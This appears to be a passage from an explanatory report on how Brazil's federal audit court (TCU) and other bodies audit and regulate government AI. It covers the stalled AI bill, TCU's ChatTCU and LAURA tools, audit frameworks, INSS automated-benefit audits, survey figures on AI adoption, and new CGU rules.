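The list also covers nine risks of regulating badly but none of the risks of having no law. Elsewhere in the report, AudTI discussed bias, breaches of privacy and malicious use, and accepted that a law could help EBIA, whose first objective concerns ethical principles. The officials AudTI met all worked for government, and some of them built AI for TCU itself. Companies and people affected by automated decisions might have named different risks.

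### The bill and the strategy since 2024

The Senate approved a revised version of bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill does not seem to have become law by late November 2026. *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) describes the rules that already applied to federal AI systems. It mentions the data protection law, information security rules and specific governance instruments, but no general AI law.

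Work on EBIA slowed in 2023 after a change of government. That October, MCTI told AudTI that its progress report for 2022 was still unfinished, and it had not published a work plan for 2023. The ministry was considering revising EBIA to merge the themes of digital education and workforce training, add cybersecurity and give more attention to public security. In July 2024 the government presented a separate Brazilian AI Plan (*Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, or PBIA).

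It is unclear whether TCU has carried out the later stage on EBIA or examined PBIA. The lack of a baseline and targets, which Sefti had criticised, would hamper any such work. With a second plan in place, TCU would also have to decide which commitments to assess against.

### Guidance for managers and for the court's staff

In July 2024 TCU approved a guide to generative AI through its *Portaria-CGTI nº 01, de 11 de julho de 2024* (2024). The introduction to TCU's *Guia de uso de inteligência artificial generativa* is addressed to the court's own employees, interns and contractors, and the guide is about using these tools safely and productively at work. It is not the guide for public managers that the court had ordered two years earlier.

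It is uncertain whether TCU has issued its guide to help ministry managers with decisions such as whether a system is worth its cost, what to require of a supplier and who will answer for mistakes. According to Queiroz, the management ministry adopted an AI governance policy for itself in April 2026 and published technical advice on developing and using AI. But a ministry cannot tell managers what TCU's auditors will accept, and Cedraz had wanted the court to write a guide mainly to give them that reassurance.

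### The court as a user of AI

In 2022, Cedraz complained that TCU's ministers hardly used AI in their decisions. The court has since become a substantial user and developer of AI. It has Alice, a program that checks tenders, and ChatTCU, a chatbot that answers staff questions about administrative services, rules and selected case law. TCU (2025) also describes ChatTCU as a platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and can work with each other and with the court's internal systems.

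Some of these tools now assist with audits. In *Arquitetura e implementação do Logical Audit Understanding & Review Assistant (LAURA)*, Farias presents a customised version of GPT that TCU auditors have used at every stage from planning to the final report. In *Além dos prompts* (Scandaroli), an auditor from AudTI proposes a more general agent for public audits.

JML Grupo (2026) reported in July that TCU had connected ChatTCU to its public search page, where it summarizes rulings and other documents. ChatTCU writes each summary when someone first opens the document and saves it for later readers, so an error could reach many people.

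This experience should make TCU a better auditor of AI, because its staff learn how such systems fail and what it takes to maintain them. Sefti had found in 2021 that the staff needed training. But the court has a conflict of interest when it audits software it supplied. In 2024 it gave ChatTCU's source code to 20 partner institutions, including public bodies, and then held a technical meeting to help them install it, according to JML Grupo's *TCU. Instituições parceiras recebem suporte técnico para implementação do ChatTCU* (2024). If one of those public bodies had problems with its version, TCU's auditors might have to examine their colleagues' code and advice.

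The conflict is manageable if developers and auditors work separately and outsiders review the court's own systems. It is harder to avoid in debates on regulation, where TCU has an interest because strict rules for government AI could also apply to ChatTCU.

### Two ways to audit an AI system

The court wanted its own audit method, and the frameworks that Sefti reviewed in 2021 gave it two quite different models. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) divides its framework into four parts:

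| Part | What auditors examine |
|---|---|
| Governance | Whether the organisation has clear goals for the system, and people who answer for it |
| Data | Whether the data are reliable, suitable and representative |
| Performance | Whether the system produces results that meet its goals |
| Monitoring | Whether the organisation checks that the system remains reliable and useful over time |

The other model came from the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. It covers a machine-learning system from data selection through training and testing to daily use, and includes fairness checks. Auditors may need to read the code, repeat the training or recalculate the system's error rate.

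For example, auditors examining Bem-te-vi, a program that sorts cases at the Superior Labour Court, could use GAO's framework to ask who is responsible for wrongly sorted cases and whether the court tracks them. With the other framework, they could run the model on old cases and count the errors themselves. GAO's approach depends more on the audited body's records.

TCU does not appear to have published a method of its own by December 2026, though it may have one for internal use. Its recent audits of the National Social Security Institute (INSS) show how it examines automated decisions.

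### Automated decisions on benefits

INSS staff decide some claims for pensions and other benefits, and an automated system decides others. In an audit for which Cedraz was rapporteur, TCU examined claims that staff had refused in 2023 and claims that the system had refused between January and May 2024. According to Correio da Manhã (2025), the auditors found that 13.20% of the manual analyses and 10.94% of the automatic ones did not follow the rules.

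The automatic system therefore did slightly better on this measure, but the comparison is weak because the two groups cover different periods and staff may have handled harder claims. Manual work also had problems. According to Anota Manaus, employees told the auditors that INSS managers valued productivity much more than the quality of the analysis.

The court gave INSS 180 days to stop granting or refusing benefits without a formal record in its task-management system. Without such a record, neither the claimant nor an auditor can easily reconstruct a decision. In an audit of INSS's automation, the federal comptroller's office (CGU) also found weaknesses in how the institute monitored its automatic procedures.

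TCU then examined the system that Dataprev, a federal technology company, had built for INSS to grant benefits automatically. It ruled on 10 June 2026 in Acórdão 1498/2026, with Bruno Dantas as rapporteur. JML Grupo's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) reports that the system had only partly achieved its aims of shortening queues and processing times, and that INSS had made no significant progress towards its target of granting 50% of benefits automatically.

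The most serious finding was that the system could grant claimants a smaller benefit than they were entitled to without telling them about a problem in their records or giving them a chance to correct it. The system used only data it treated as valid and ignored any record with a problem, such as an inconsistency in a person's employment history. A test of the system's arithmetic alone would miss this, because the amount could be correct for the data it used.

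TCU ordered INSS to change its systems and procedures within 180 days so that claimants receive the undisputed amount and a formal notice of any problem that, if corrected, could increase it. The court also recommended that INSS and Dataprev check whether newer technology had overcome the old system's limits. Unlike the 2022 ruling, this ruling required a federal body to act.

JML Grupo does not call the system AI or mention a special method for auditing AI. A program that compares records with legal conditions may be entirely rule-based, which would have excluded it from the 2021 survey but not from the court's later work. The INSS audits show that TCU can find serious faults in automated decisions with ordinary audit methods, but they don't show that it has tried the method for auditing AI that it ordered in 2022.

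### How far AI had spread by 2026

The court had also ordered periodic assessments of maturity. It had probably not repeated the assessment by 2024, since AudTI's report that year listed the 2021 survey as the only earlier TCU work on the subject. More recent figures come from a survey of technology use in government by Cetic.br, the research centre of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br). CGI.br published the 2025 edition in July 2026, and *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026) reports the main results.

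| | TCU's 2021 survey | CGI.br's 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share using AI | 28% | 59% overall (70% of federal and 58% of state bodies) |
| Bodies covered | Federal only, with many universities and regional courts | Federal and state, across the branches of government |
| What counted | Machine learning only | Several kinds of AI, including automated workflows |

The figures of 28% and 59% do not show that use doubled. The overall 59% is close to the state figure, so state bodies must far outnumber federal ones in that total. The 70% for federal bodies is a closer match, but CGI.br surveyed a different group of organisations and defined AI more broadly. The most common application was automating processes and workflows, and rule-based software, which TCU excluded, can do much of that. Generative AI had also become widely available between the two surveys.

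Camargo's figures for the branches of government need particular care. The article gives the share of judicial bodies using AI as 94% in one place and 99% in another. It gives the executive's share as 34%, which would fit the overall 59% only if nearly four in ten surveyed bodies were outside the executive.

Federal use of AI has nevertheless almost certainly grown a lot. Queiroz reports that the government counted 182 AI systems in operation in 2025 and more than 300, in 78 bodies, by November 2026, with another 600 in development. The main obstacle seems to have changed less. According to Jornal de Brasília's *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos federais e estaduais* (2026), the main barrier in CGI.br's survey was a lack of training, which is similar to the main barrier in TCU's survey, a shortage of skills. The management minister, Esther Dweck, said in November that more than 250,000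 public employees had taken part in AI training, but did not say how many had learned to audit algorithms or supervise automated decisions.

The way the government uses AI is also changing. In 2021 most systems helped officials with internal work. By November 2026 the government had specialised chatbots for 44 public policies. It also had two more services ready to launch that would let citizens change official records through a conversation. A chatbot that can alter records may not only mislead people with wrong answers but also create false entries that someone then has to find and correct. Dweck said the applications had been trained to work without any errors, but gave no accuracy figures.

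### The search for common rules

TCU scheduled a forum for 12 November 2026 on rules for AI across the public sector. The minister Augusto Nardes was to lead it at TCU's headquarters in Brasília, with representatives of the Supreme Federal Court, the Chamber of Deputies and other bodies. Jornal Plateia's *TCU reúne três poderes em Brasília para definir as regras e limites* (2026) reported that the day would end with the signing of a letter of commitment on integrity, algorithmic transparency and legal safeguards. Nardes argued that oversight should not block innovation but that AI needed clear ethical limits and data protection.

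Both that article and Jornal de Brasília's *TCU reúne Três Poderes para fechar regras de uso da IA* (2026) were published before the forum, so they describe only what the organisers planned. It is unconfirmed whether the participants signed the letter, or in what form. Any such letter would depend on each institution to carry out its promises.

The CGU, the federal executive's internal auditor, soon assessed the existing rules less favourably. Its audit found that they were weak and varied from one public body to another, Nogueira (2026) reported on 24 November in *CGU cobra regras obrigatórias e transparência para uso de inteligência artificial*. The CGU called for mandatory rules and greater transparency. The Digital Government Secretariat replied that it was already preparing a unified policy.

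Dweck had announced the same policy the day before. It is meant to set common guidelines and cover the assessment and reduction of risks. She did not say whether risk assessments would be compulsory for every system, whether the policy would cover systems already in use, or how many of those had been formally assessed. In 2025 only 44 bodies had their own AI guidelines.

The CGU then adopted binding rules for itself in an order dated 2 December. *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas* (Queiroz, 2026) explains that CGU officials must review the output of AI systems, more closely where the risks are greater, and remain personally responsible for their decisions. Where possible, the CGU must also keep track of the data used to develop and run each system, so that auditors can look for errors and bias. It has 180 days to make its existing systems comply.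 The order does not bind other federal bodies, and the unified policy was still in preparation in late November.
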